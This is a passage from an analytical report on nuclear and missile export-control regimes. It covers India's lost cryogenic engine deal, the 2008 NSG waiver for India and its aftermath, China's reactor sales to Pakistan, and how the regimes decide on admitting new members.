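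A better study would follow countries before and after they adopted controls and compare them with similar countries that had not yet done so. One case could be the Philippines, which passed its law in 2015 and by 2022 was considering joining one of the regimes, partly to attract investment in high-value technology. If its imports of controlled goods rose faster than its neighbours' after the law took effect, and its imports of other goods did not, the members' explanation would look much stronger.

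Even then, the result would only partly answer the critics, because such studies measure what happens to a country that adopts controls, and the critics are asking about countries that suppliers distrust. If adopting controls makes suppliers more willing to sell, they must have been less willing before. A member could call this change in sales a reward for responsible behaviour, while a critic could call the same change a penalty for not copying the members' rules.

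### The rocket engine India could not learn to make

India's rocket programme is the best-known case of a peaceful programme losing technology. In January 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with Glavkosmos, a Soviet space trading organisation, for cryogenic engines and the know-how to build them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust for their weight than other common rocket fuels. India wanted one for the top stage of a new rocket, the GSLV, so it could launch its own heavy communications satellites instead of paying foreigners to launch them.

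The United States objected that the sale breached the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which treat large space rockets like missiles. The worry about India had some basis, since its Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used a first stage taken from an Indian space rocket. But that stage burned solid fuel, which can sit ready in a missile for years. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253°C, so a crew would have to fuel the missile shortly before launch, and no country has deployed a ballistic missile that runs on it. American and French companies had also competed for the engine contract, and many Indians suspected that the objection was commercial.

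In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. Russia, which had inherited the contract, wanted access to the commercial launch market and a part in the American-led space station, and in July 1993 it agreed to withhold the know-how. India received seven finished engines instead and in 1994 began developing its own.

The GSLV first flew in April 2001 with a Russian engine in its top stage, several years later than India had planned. The first flight with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014. American pressure does not account for all of the 20 years. Cryogenic engines are very hard to build, and India would have needed years to master them even with Russian teachers. In 1994 Indian police also arrested the project's lead engineer on spying charges that proved false. Still, losing the Russian know-how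 must have delayed the programme considerably.

The refusal appears to have done little to limit India's missiles. India went on to build long-range solid-fuel missiles and tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in 2012. The best defence of the refusal is that an exception for India would have made it harder to refuse rocket technology to other governments that promised to launch only satellites. That matters for a rule meant to apply to everyone, but the refusal still harmed India's space programme.

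A count of refused licences would leave out this case, because neither Russia nor India belonged to the MTCR at the time and no member had turned down a licence. Instead, the United States used sanctions to enforce the standard set by the members' guidelines. The case supports the critics' claim that the rules can hold back peaceful work, but it also shows how hard it is to separate a regime's influence from that of its most powerful member.

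### A study that could settle the question

The thresholds in the control lists make it possible to measure the controls' effect. A vacuum pump with a 370-millimetre inlet does almost the same work as one at the NSG's 380-millimetre threshold, but normally needs no licence. Researchers could compare orders for pumps just above and just below the threshold, from buyers in member states and from similar buyers outside. If outside buyers got the smaller pumps as quickly as member-state buyers but waited much longer for the larger ones, or gave up on them, the control would be the likely cause. If they had trouble getting both sizes, the cause would more likely be money, sanctions or nervous sellers.

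The researchers would have to start with enquiries, because the customers that a company turns away never reach a licensing office. They would need manufacturers' order books as well as government files, and would have to record delays, conditions and whether the buyer found another supplier. Some buyers would choose the smaller pump to avoid the paperwork, and the researchers should count that as a burden too, though often a small one. Catch-all controls can also block the sale of a small pump, so the researchers would have to separate those cases.

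This would show how much trade the controls prevent, but not how much of it was peaceful. To find that out, independent reviewers with access to intelligence would have to re-examine a sample of refusals after perhaps ten years and check what had since been learned about each buyer. Pakistan has proposed a review of refusals at the UN, but members would be unlikely to trust such a review with intelligence files. They could instead appoint their own reviewers and publish only the totals. If most refused buyers proved to have links to weapons programmes, that would vindicate the members, even if some countries faced very high refusal rates. If many proved to be ordinary factories and hospitals, the critics would have the evidence they lacked in 2022.

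EU governments could take a first step much sooner by publishing the number of applications and refusals and the typical waiting time for each destination, with small countries grouped together to protect individual companies. They already collect most of the data they would need.

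## The 2008 waiver for India

In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made full-scope safeguards a condition for selling reactors, fuel and other trigger-list items to any non-nuclear-weapon state. Until 2008, a company had little reason to apply for a licence to sell India a power reactor, because its government had probably already agreed to refuse. On 6 September 2008 the members lifted the condition for India alone. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and meant to keep its weapons, and its 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

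### Why India could not meet the condition

The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains. To satisfy the 1992 condition, India would have had to open all its nuclear material to inspectors who check that none of it goes into weapons. In practice it would have had to disarm, which it had no intention of doing after testing again in May 1998.

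Russia sold to India anyway, under two disputed exceptions in the guidelines. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes how the other members responded. Russia said that a 1988 agreement with India, which predated the condition, covered its sale of power reactors. The United States asked for proof that the agreement included a commercial contract, but Russia never produced any. In 2001, Russia also sent fuel to the Tarapur power station, claiming that safety required it. Nearly all the other members objected, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004. When Russia resumed it in 2006, few members complained, because by then the United States was also seeking an exception for India.

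### From the joint statement to the first draft

In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the civil ones. In March 2006, Singh specified that India would put 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors under inspection. It would leave out the other eight and two fast breeder reactors, which produce more material suited to bombs than they consume as fuel. Six of the 14 were already under inspection through older agreements, so the offer added eight more.

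In December 2006, the US Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed nuclear trade with India but required the trade to stop if India tested a nuclear device again, unless the president intervened. The act also tightly limited sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The US and Indian governments agreed on the terms of their trade in July 2007.

India's inspection agreement with the IAEA nearly brought down Singh's government. The communist parties that supported the government in parliament opposed closer ties with the United States, and Singh survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 votes to 256. The IAEA normally signs a separate agreement for each plant in countries outside the NPT, but India's covered whatever plants it chose to add over time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, Pakistan complained that the agency's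 board was being asked to approve the agreement without knowing which plants it covered. India circulated a list ten days later, and the board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

The two sides never publicly agreed on how long the inspections would last. The preamble mentions India's right to take "corrective" steps if foreign fuel supplies stop, and Indian officials told their public that inspections would be permanent only if the fuel supply was. An IAEA source replied that a preamble creates no rights and that India could not end inspections on its own.

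### Two meetings in Vienna

On 6 August 2008, the United States gave its proposal to Germany, which chaired the NSG that year. India had already seen the proposal. Indian Express' *Before NSG, US gives India waiver draft* (2008) reported in late July that the US and Indian governments were exchanging drafts and that India wanted no explicit link between a nuclear test and the end of trade.

India got what it wanted in the U.S. proposal. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, compared the proposal with an American draft from March 2006. The earlier draft let a government sell to India only while that government was satisfied that India was keeping all its non-proliferation promises. The new draft listed the promises but did not make trade depend on them.

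The members met on 21 and 22 August and proposed more than 50 amendments. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon, and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. Several members also wanted regular reviews of India's conduct. Canada and Japan reportedly supported some of the amendments.

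American and Indian officials then spent 24 hours revising the text between themselves, according to *India, U.S. agree on amended NSG draft waiver* (Varadarajan, 2008). Germany sent the revised text to the other members a few days before they met again on 4 September. *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate* (Kimball, 2008) called the changes cosmetic. One change let any member call a meeting if "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", which the guidelines already allowed.

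The second meeting began badly for India. Two days earlier, Howard Berman, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of the US House of Representatives, had released answers that the State Department had given him and asked him to keep private. In them, the department said that US promises to supply fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Ireland and New Zealand asked why the NSG should settle for less than the United States expected for itself.

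Varadarajan (2008), in *Thirty words that saved the day*, traces the turning point to a German suggestion that India set out its policies in a statement to the members. India's foreign minister did so on 5 September, repeating in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) that India would keep its "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", would not use nuclear weapons first and would not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. None of this was new, but it gave reluctant governments something to cite at home. The six still wanted to tie the waiver to India's promises. Norway, the Netherlands and others suggested mentioning the statement at the start of the paragraph that allowed the trade, and India warily agreed.

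The six did not get their automatic cut-off. India opposed it, and so did Russia and France, which did not want a committee to take that decision for them.

By Varadarajan's account, Austria, China, Ireland and New Zealand were still undecided at two o'clock on Saturday morning. In a slightly different account posted by Pacific Forum (2019), New Zealand had already accepted the text and China was reportedly encouraging Austria and Ireland to hold out. American officials kept telephoning, and Lewis (2008) wrote that it apparently took a call from Bush to President Hu Jintao to overcome China's opposition. When the members reconvened at eleven, nobody objected. One diplomat told Reuters that there had been "no clapping, nothing", and that many delegates felt the Americans had pressured them.

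Austria said it had obtained a formal pledge from India to keep its promises and its test moratorium, according to China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008). But the American draft had included the moratorium from the start, so Austria mainly gained a mention that India had repeated it. Under the consensus rule, Austria and Ireland had the same veto as the United States, but it would have been hard for either to use it alone against Washington.

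### What the decision says

The IAEA published the decision as INFCIRC/734. The English wording here follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008).

Paragraph 1 sets out general aims and notes India's energy needs. Paragraph 2 lists seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

- separating its civil plants from its military ones and declaring the civil ones to the IAEA;
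- negotiating the inspection agreement;
- promising to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for its civil plants;
- not transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lack it;
- setting up effective export controls;
- matching its control lists to the NSG's and promising to follow the guidelines;
- continuing its moratorium on tests, and being ready to negotiate a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

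Paragraph 3, the waiver itself, lets members sell India trigger-list items for peaceful use in civil plants that the IAEA inspects, "notwithstanding" the paragraphs that require full-scope safeguards. A second clause does the same for dual-use items. All the other guidelines still apply. Members may therefore sell uranium for an inspected reactor in Rajasthan but not for a plant that India keeps closed to inspectors. No member has to sell anything, but members must tell one another at each plenary which trigger-list transfers to India they have approved.

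| Subject | US draft, 6 August | Decision, 6 September |
|---|---|---|
| India's promises | Members act "in view of" them | Members act "based on" them, as India repeated them on 5 September |
| If something goes wrong | Members consult through regular channels | If any member thinks it necessary, all must meet and then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | No special mention | Existing call for restraint still applies |
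| Reports on sales to India | None | At each plenary |
| Consultation on future amendments | With all adherents, plus "participation of India in the decisions" | With India only |

The last row matters to states with no other stake in India's deal. The American draft asked the NSG's chair to show proposed amendments to every outside state that adhered to the guidelines, on a non-discriminatory basis, and to invite comments. In the final text, members replaced this general offer, which reformers still want in some form, with a right for India alone. They also removed the phrase about India taking part in decisions, which Kimball had said would amount to a veto.

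The decision does not directly specify what would happen if India tested again. Any member could call a meeting, and under paragraph 16 the members could then agree to stop supplies, but only by consensus, so one friendly government could prevent a collective cut-off. Each government could still stop its own sales, and American law would normally require the United States to do so. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan called an end to trade "the logical consequence". Indian officials read the words "without prejudice to national positions", which Argentina and Brazil had added for their own reasons, as giving a friendly supplier room to continue supplies. India has not tested since, so nobody knows which reading would prevail.

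### What outside states could see at the time

An outside state that relied on official documents would have learned almost nothing before the decision. After the August meeting, the members published one sentence, which said they had "exchanged views in a constructive manner". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), issued on 6 September, announced that the members had adopted a statement on India by consensus but did not give its contents. The IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 10 de septiembre de 2008* (2008), the Spanish version of INFCIRC/734, is dated 17 September, 11 days after the decision.

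Nearly everything else came from leaks. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, published the first draft on 13 August, eight days before the members met. It obtained the second on 3 September, the day before the next meeting. By 7 September it had put the final text on its website, where the Indian press found it (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). In Pakistan, the newspaper Dawn reported on the leaked first draft and said the American mission in Vienna had declined to comment. Pakistan's government may have had better sources, in China for example, but a small country with no friendly government in the group depended on what an advocacy group could obtain.

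Even the final text, INFCIRC/734, left out an important understanding. Several members had resisted the waiver because it did not ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. A diplomat told Varadarajan that governments had assured one another that they did not intend to sell India such equipment, and had recorded this in national statements kept in the group's internal files. Ireland published its own statement, so outsiders learned of the assurance.

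Unlike every other outside state, India saw the first draft before the members did, rewrote the second with the United States and settled the final wording during the meeting. It probably had more influence on the text than most members did.

### The argument for the waiver

Supporters of the waiver took it as given that India would keep its weapons. Decades of restrictions had failed to prevent that, although they had held back its nuclear power stations. The restrictions had also left most of its reactors uninspected, because a country that cannot buy abroad has little reason to let inspectors in. In exchange for trade, the NSG could get concessions India might agree to, such as inspections at eight more reactors, an additional protocol and export controls that matched the group's lists. The export controls mattered because India could make much of the listed equipment itself, and selling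 it freely could have undone the work of all 45 members.

They also thought India had earned different treatment. It had misused Canadian and American supplies for its 1974 test, but it had not spread bomb technology to others. Mukherjee called its record "impeccable", which was somewhat exaggerated. Pakistan's record was plainly worse because of the A. Q. Khan network. India also had hundreds of millions of people with little or no electricity and was burning a lot of coal. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, called the waiver a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework".

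Hibbs adds motives that officials mentioned less often in Vienna. American strategists wanted India as a counterweight to China, and companies in the United States, France and Russia hoped to sell India reactors. These motives help explain why the United States pressed so hard, though they don't refute the argument about inspections.

### The argument against it

On the day of the decision, Kimball (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" in *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India"*. Most of the world's countries had given up nuclear weapons by treaty and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, partly in return for nuclear trade. India now got the trade while keeping its weapons, and its promises were political, so a later government could withdraw them. India had not signed the treaty banning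 nuclear tests and was still producing material for bombs, whereas four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had said they had stopped producing it.

Critics also worried that importing fuel could free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose India mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its inspected reactors need 300. Without imports, it has 100 tonnes left for everything else, including weapons. If it buys the 300 abroad, it can use all 400 of its own in uninspected plants, even if all the imported uranium stays in civil reactors. Kimball predicted that Pakistan would respond by making more bomb material.

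The damage to the full-scope rule could last longer than any of this. The NPT's parties had endorsed the rule in 1995, and the suppliers had told every buyer that it applied equally to all. In 2008 the suppliers showed that a sufficiently large and useful country could get it changed. Two Democratic members of Congress warned that the NSG "would vote itself out of existence" if it waived the rule unconditionally. Pakistan had asked for the same treatment since 2005 and received no offer.

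### Inspections, uranium and bombs since 2008

India kept its promise on inspections. It brought its IAEA safeguards agreement into force in 2009, and by the end of 2014 it had placed all 14 reactors it had promised under the agreement. Its additional protocol also came into force in 2014. This is the best result the waiver's supporters can cite, though the real gain was eight of those reactors, and the protocol gives inspectors no access to the weapons programme.

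India did not fully separate its civil and military nuclear plants. The eight power reactors it left out of inspection supply electricity to ordinary customers, but the plutonium in their spent fuel is available for weapons. India also offered a reprocessing plant at Tarapur for inspection only while the plant handles fuel from inspected reactors. The IAEA can confirm that the material it inspects stays in civil use, but it has no say over what happens in similar reactors that it does not inspect. India decided for itself which plants to classify as civil, and the NSG accepted this in advance.

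A shortage of fuel kept Indian reactors running at about half their capacity in 2008. With uranium imported from suppliers including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, the figure rose to about 80% within five or six years. Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India more than a decade ago but only completed the arrangement that allows exports in July 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) reports. IANS's *Uranium deal with Australia lifts fuel hurdle for India’s nuclear power projects* (2026) links the delay to concerns over safeguards. Some members evidently wanted stricter terms than the waiver required.

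It is harder to tell whether the imports also helped India to build bombs. SIPRI's estimate of India's arsenal rose from 60–70 warheads at the start of 2008 to about 180 in January 2025. Its estimate for Pakistan, which received no waiver, rose from 60 to about 170 over the same period. India might have built as many warheads without foreign uranium, since the number also depends on how much plutonium its reactors and reprocessing plants can produce. But both arsenals grew, as critics had predicted. The argument about freed uranium is sound in principle, but only India knows where its own uranium went. *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (Mukherji, 2026) raised the question again in July 2026.

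In 2011 the members closed one of the gaps that had worried the six by agreeing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to parties to the NPT, a condition that excludes India.

### Who built reactors in India

The waiver produced far fewer reactors than its supporters expected. The US Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, partly so that American companies would not fall behind French and Russian ones. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, later negotiated the outlines of a deal for six reactors, possibly worth more than $20 billion, and Électricité de France planned another six. Construction appears not to have begun on any of them by August 2026.

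The totals support this. IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026) reports that India was operating 24 reactors and building nine more, and that the nine had a combined capacity of 7.5 gigawatts. Four of the nine are Russian reactors of about one gigawatt each, at Kudankulam in southern India. The other five average 0.7 gigawatts, the size of India's own standard design and much smaller than anything Westinghouse or the French had planned to build. A 2010 Indian law discouraged both suppliers by exposing them to claims after an accident. Westinghouse also went bankrupt in 2017.

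Russia did better, and by June 2026 it was the only country building reactors under the waiver, although the United States had done the most to obtain it. The two Russian reactors connected to the grid at Kudankulam in 2013 and 2016 did not depend on the waiver, because Russia had sold them under its 1988 agreement. By August 2008 Russia had negotiated the sale of four more, subject to the NSG's approval. According to World Nuclear News' *Reactor pressure vessel installed at Indian nuclear plant* (2026), construction of the first pair began in 2017 and of the second in 2021, and all four were still unfinished in June 2026. Eighteen years after the decision, no foreign reactor that needed the waiver had supplied India with electricity.

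### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan got no waiver, but it did get reactors from China, which had sold it two, at Chashma in Punjab, before joining the NSG in 2004. When it joined, China told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for those two reactors, but did not mention any plans to sell Pakistan more reactors.

In 2010 China announced that it would build two more reactors at Chashma. It told the NSG that the full-scope condition did not apply because the reactors were "grandfathered" under an agreement made with Pakistan before 2004. The United States has formally contested this. Russia made a similar argument about Kudankulam, and China, like Russia, has been unwilling to show the contract. Hibbs found that by 2017 most members had stopped pursuing the matter at NSG meetings.

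China then sold Pakistan two larger reactors for a site at Karachi, and in June 2023 it signed a $4.8 billion deal for a fifth reactor at Chashma. World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) reports that workers lifted the inner dome into place in November 2026 and that the reactor should start generating in September 2030. Pakistan has six operating power reactors, which produce about 17% of its electricity. Four of them are Chinese reactors that China did not mention in 2004. Since 2008, Pakistan has obtained more working reactors under a disputed claim than India has under its waiver.

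China probably wanted to sell Pakistan more reactors regardless of the waiver. Pakistani officials said as early as 2006 that China intended to do so but would wait to announce the sales until the Indian deal had gone through, which suggests that it expected the exception for India to make them easier to defend. The exception did weaken American objections to the sales, because the United States had just persuaded the group to set aside the same condition for a friend, even though it was the group's main one.

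The IAEA inspects the reactors China supplied to Pakistan, so the sales meet the NPT's minimum but not the suppliers' stricter condition. The suppliers' group suspended that condition for India on published terms. China instead declared that the condition did not apply to its sales, so Pakistan took on no new commitments and the group's members have no terms to enforce. Those who opposed India's waiver as unfair to Pakistan might reasonably have preferred that Pakistan receive a waiver too.

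### An exception open to any state

According to Hibbs, the United States at first considered asking the NSG to lift the condition if India met specific criteria. Instead, the United States, France and Russia insisted on a unique exception for India, with no conditions or criteria. During the debate, China urged the group to decide on the basis of "non-discrimination", which many members took as a plea for Pakistan.

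A criteria-based exception would have set out what any country outside the NPT must do before members could sell to it. Much would have depended on which criteria the members chose. Kimball wanted India to stop making bomb material and make its test moratorium binding. Those would have been good criteria, but neither India nor Pakistan would have met them in 2008, and India had said repeatedly that it would walk away from such terms. Kimball's answer was "so be it". Supporters of the waiver would have replied that the eight extra reactors would then have stayed closed to inspectors.

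The members could instead have turned the seven steps in paragraph 2 into general criteria by removing India's name. India would have qualified the same day. Pakistan would have been closer to qualifying than its critics might expect, because it already had its own moratorium on tests and the IAEA inspected all its power reactors, but not all of India's at the time. However, Pakistan had no additional protocol, and the Khan network gave strong reason to doubt its export controls. The members could have dealt with that doubt by requiring, say, ten years without a serious breach. Pakistan would still have been refused in 2008, but for a published reason that it could do something about.

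One serious objection to a standing exception is that it shows countries they can keep nuclear weapons and still trade, whereas a single exception limits the damage to one country. The members could have reduced this risk by excluding any state that had ever belonged to the NPT, so that nobody gained by leaving it. They would still have had to decide by consensus whether a country met the criteria, and members friendly to its rival could have blocked it whatever its record. It would also have been obvious that criteria written to fit India were meant for India.

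Even so, the members would have had a better answer to the charge of favouritism. India kept its main promises, so the waiver is fairly easy to defend as a bargain with India. But the members never said what another country would have to do to get the same terms, which makes the waiver much harder to defend as the policy of a group that asks other countries to trust its rules.

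## How members decide whom to admit

The 2008 waiver let India buy reactors and fuel but did not make it a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). India applied for membership in May 2016, Pakistan followed within days, and more than ten years later the members have not agreed to admit either. Each regime publishes a list of what its members look for in an applicant. Meeting those criteria is not enough, because every member must consent, and a single unfriendly government can block an applicant with a perfect record.

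### Requirements and considerations

The NSG first adopted written rules on admission in 1993 and fuller ones in 2001. IDSA's *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a paper from a defence institute funded by the Indian government, reprints the 2001 rules. They list five factors that members "should" consider. A new member should be able to supply listed goods, or at least handle them in transit. It should follow the guidelines and have an export-control law that gives effect to them. It should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or a similar treaty and comply with it. This treaty factor includes full-scope safeguards, but only "as appropriate". Finally, a new member should support international efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

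In 2011, when the United States was promoting India's membership, it gave the other members a paper that stressed the word "should" and argued that a candidate need not meet every factor. The officials who drafted the rules had evidently thought the same. They had considered making an additional protocol on inspections one of the factors, and many members saw no difficulty because a country without one could still get in. The members left it out anyway, partly because some of them had not accepted such a protocol themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page still calls the five points "factors taken into account".

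The one firm condition for applying under the 2001 rules is that a government "must have adhered" to both sets of guidelines, by sending a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), before the members consider its application.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) commits its members to even less. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members "tend to consider" whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, has a lasting commitment to it and enforces effective export controls. Hibbs reports that members agreed early on that a transparent system of admission criteria would not be workable.

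The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contains two versions of its membership conditions. Under a 1998 description, a state "must" produce or export arms or industrial equipment, adhere to the relevant non-proliferation regimes and treaties, and maintain fully effective export controls. The founding document lists the same points only as factors for members to consider. India's admission in 2017 is easier to reconcile with the founding document, because India has never joined the NPT, one of the treaties that document names.

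Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added guidelines for applicants in 2014, which are included in the group's compendium (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). An applicant should submit a file covering, among other things, how many export licences it has issued, where the goods went and how it punishes violations. The members then judge the application "at their discretion" and owe the applicant no explanation.

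| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm requirements | Prior adherence to the guidelines; acceptance by every member | Acceptance by every member | Acceptance by every member |
| Factors that members weigh | Ability to supply or tranship listed goods; export-control law; NPT or similar treaty; support for non-proliferation | Benefit to non-proliferation; lasting commitment; enforced export controls | Production or export of arms or industrial equipment; use of Wassenaar's lists; adherence to other regimes and treaties; effective export controls |
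| Latest admission | Serbia, 2013 | India, 2016 | India, 2017 |

### How one member stops an application

Suppose a small trading country that already adheres to the NSG guidelines wants to join the group. It tells the chair, who informs the members and gives an opinion on the country's merits. The chair can refer the matter to the annual plenary or ask the members to decide in writing by a certain date. If they decide in writing, the country is admitted only when all 48 have replied to accept it, so a government can hold up the application by not answering. At the plenary, any member can hold it up by objecting.

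The procedure does not require the objecting member to give a reason or to connect its objection with the five factors. The applicant has nobody to appeal to, and its application can stay open for years.

This makes it easy for members to use the veto in disputes unrelated to export controls. In October 2015 Italy reportedly held up India's application to the MTCR because India was prosecuting two Italian marines for killing two fishermen. India let the second marine go home in May 2016 and joined the regime the next month, though its export controls had probably not improved much since October.

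Cyprus, by contrast, is the only European Union country outside Wassenaar. It is also outside the MTCR, although it recently became the fourth state to adhere through that regime's official procedure. Turkey belongs to both regimes and does not recognise the Cypriot government, and the usual explanation is that Turkey objects. The regimes don't comment on such matters. Cyprus and Turkey both joined the NSG in 2000, which may be how they avoided the problem there.

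Eight other EU countries, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia, are also outside the MTCR. All apply its control list through EU law, so weak rules on paper are unlikely to be the reason. Some may never have pressed to join, so a private dispute may not explain every case. But the regime admitted no new members between Bulgaria in 2004 and India in 2016, a period when most of these countries were already in the EU. In *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, a SIPRI report based partly on interviews with delegates, Brockmann (2019) notes that even fairly like-minded governments often struggle to agree on new members.

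The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests deciding procedural matters by a majority or two-thirds vote, so that no single state could hold up an admission for political reasons. A two-thirds rule would probably have let Cyprus in long ago. But under such a rule any member could be outvoted and have to accept a state it distrusts, so members are unlikely to adopt it.

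The NSG calls its members "participating governments" rather than "members". According to a paper from ORF, an Indian think tank, the group chose this term to discourage outside states from seeing it as a club or a cartel. The term may make little difference to an applicant that has waited ten years for a reply.

### Seats won in the 1990s and after

| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
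| Argentina | 1994 | 1993 | 1996 |
| South Africa | 1995 | 1995 | Member, but not a founder |
| Brazil | 1996 | 1995 | Not a member |
| China | 2004 | Applied in 2004, not admitted | Not a member |
| India | Applied in 2016, not admitted | 2016 | 2017 |
| Pakistan | Applied in 2016, not admitted | Not a member | Not a member |

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa are the usual examples of countries that earned admission. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Argentina gave up the Condor, a ballistic missile. An agreement that put all nuclear material in Argentina under IAEA inspection came into force in March 1994, and the NSG admitted the country at its plenary the following month.

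Being outside the NPT has not always barred a state from joining the NSG. Brazil entered the group in 1996 but did not join the treaty until 1998, and Argentina did not join the treaty until 1995. IDSA says that in those years the members instead had an unwritten requirement of full-scope safeguards. Argentina and Brazil met that requirement but India does not, which limits how far India can rely on them as precedents.

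The MTCR was less strict. Hibbs writes that the United States and other members interpreted the guidelines generously so that Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea could join without abandoning offensive missiles. India later joined while it was still building nuclear missiles. Argentina, which joined before these four countries, had to give up its offensive missiles.

The NSG's one firm condition was that a state had to adhere to the group's guidelines before applying to join. The members bent this condition for China in 2004. China's letter to the IAEA said it would act in accordance with the guidelines "once admitted into NSG", and the members admitted China anyway. IDSA, an Indian institute, cites this to argue that China is in no position to demand strict rules for India. The institute has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the wording of the letter supports its account of China's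 entry.

China did worse with the other regimes. It applied to the MTCR in 2004, but the United States continued to oppose it, particularly over alleged missile-related exports to North Korea and Pakistan. Sources disagree on whether it ever applied to Wassenaar. SIPRI counts Wassenaar among China's stalled applications, but a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post in February 2026 that China had "never actually applied". The newspaper also cites a 2015 report by the NGO Saferworld, which supports the diplomat's account by finding that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the MTCR admitted it. China held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar on control principles and best practices, the last in 2008. But Wassenaar does not name its applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether China ever submitted a formal request.

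William Reinsch, the American official then responsible for export controls, told a Senate hearing in April 2000 that several Wassenaar members saw China as an important market rather than a threat and wanted it to join. He added that China did not yet meet international norms on arms sales and non-proliferation.

The factors still matter in these cases. South Africa could not have joined the NSG while it kept its nuclear bombs, and Argentina joined only after inspectors had access to all its nuclear material. But members have applied the factors less strictly to countries they particularly wanted to admit. Even open support from the United States, France and Russia did not get India into the NSG, because another powerful member opposed its bid.

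### India, Pakistan and the criteria of 2016

The NSG began discussing India's membership in 2011. Several members urged the United States not to repeat the pressure it had used to get the waiver. In 2016 the United States pressed them hard again, hoping to settle the matter before President Obama left office in January 2017.

Supporters of India's admission argued that a group of nuclear suppliers needs every country with advanced nuclear technology. Reitmann lists the main objections: India already followed the guidelines without being a member, another member would make consensus harder, and admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT would contradict the group's principles. Members also worried that India, if admitted first, could veto Pakistan's admission forever.

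France had also turned down an Indian request for enrichment equipment under the 2011 rule that reserves such technology for NPT parties. According to Hibbs, India told suppliers that it would try to reverse this rule if it joined. All the other members would have had to agree, which was unlikely. But as a member, India could have stopped them from tightening the guidelines further.

At their plenary in Seoul in June 2016, the members did not agree on whether to admit India. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and later became head of the IAEA, then tried to find terms that would suit any applicant outside the NPT. Kimball, the American critic of the 2008 waiver, published an account of Grossi's draft that December. The draft set out nine commitments, including separating civil from military nuclear plants, opening the civil ones to inspection, having an additional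 protocol in force and not testing nuclear weapons. Grossi also got India to agree in principle that, once it was a member, it would not block Pakistan's admission.

The draft looked general but fitted India much better than Pakistan. India had already done or promised most of these things in return for the waiver. Pakistan had no additional protocol and had never drawn up a separation plan. After the Seoul meeting, *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion piece in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, had already argued that criteria written with one state in mind are really conditions for that state, and that the members should instead set a demanding standard that both countries would have to change their policies to meet.

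A neutral standard for India and Pakistan is hard to find. The Pakistani writer wanted credit for nuclear security, on which an international index had scored Pakistan above India. IDSA proposes counting how many previously uninspected reactors an applicant opens to inspectors. India scores eight and Pakistan none, but Pakistan had none to offer because the IAEA was already inspecting all its power reactors. India scores higher on this test because it had kept so many reactors closed to inspectors. IDSA's comparison of the two countries' exports is stronger, since Pakistan has nothing to offset the record of the A. Q. Khan network.

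Grossi's proposal would have failed even with better drafting, because China had come to insist that India join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would have required India to give up its weapons. No criteria for admitting states outside the treaty could satisfy a member that wanted no such states admitted. The demand also ruled out China's ally Pakistan, and many members concluded that China was not serious about getting Pakistan admitted. By the end of 2016, according to Hibbs, the United States may have overcome nearly all the other resistance.

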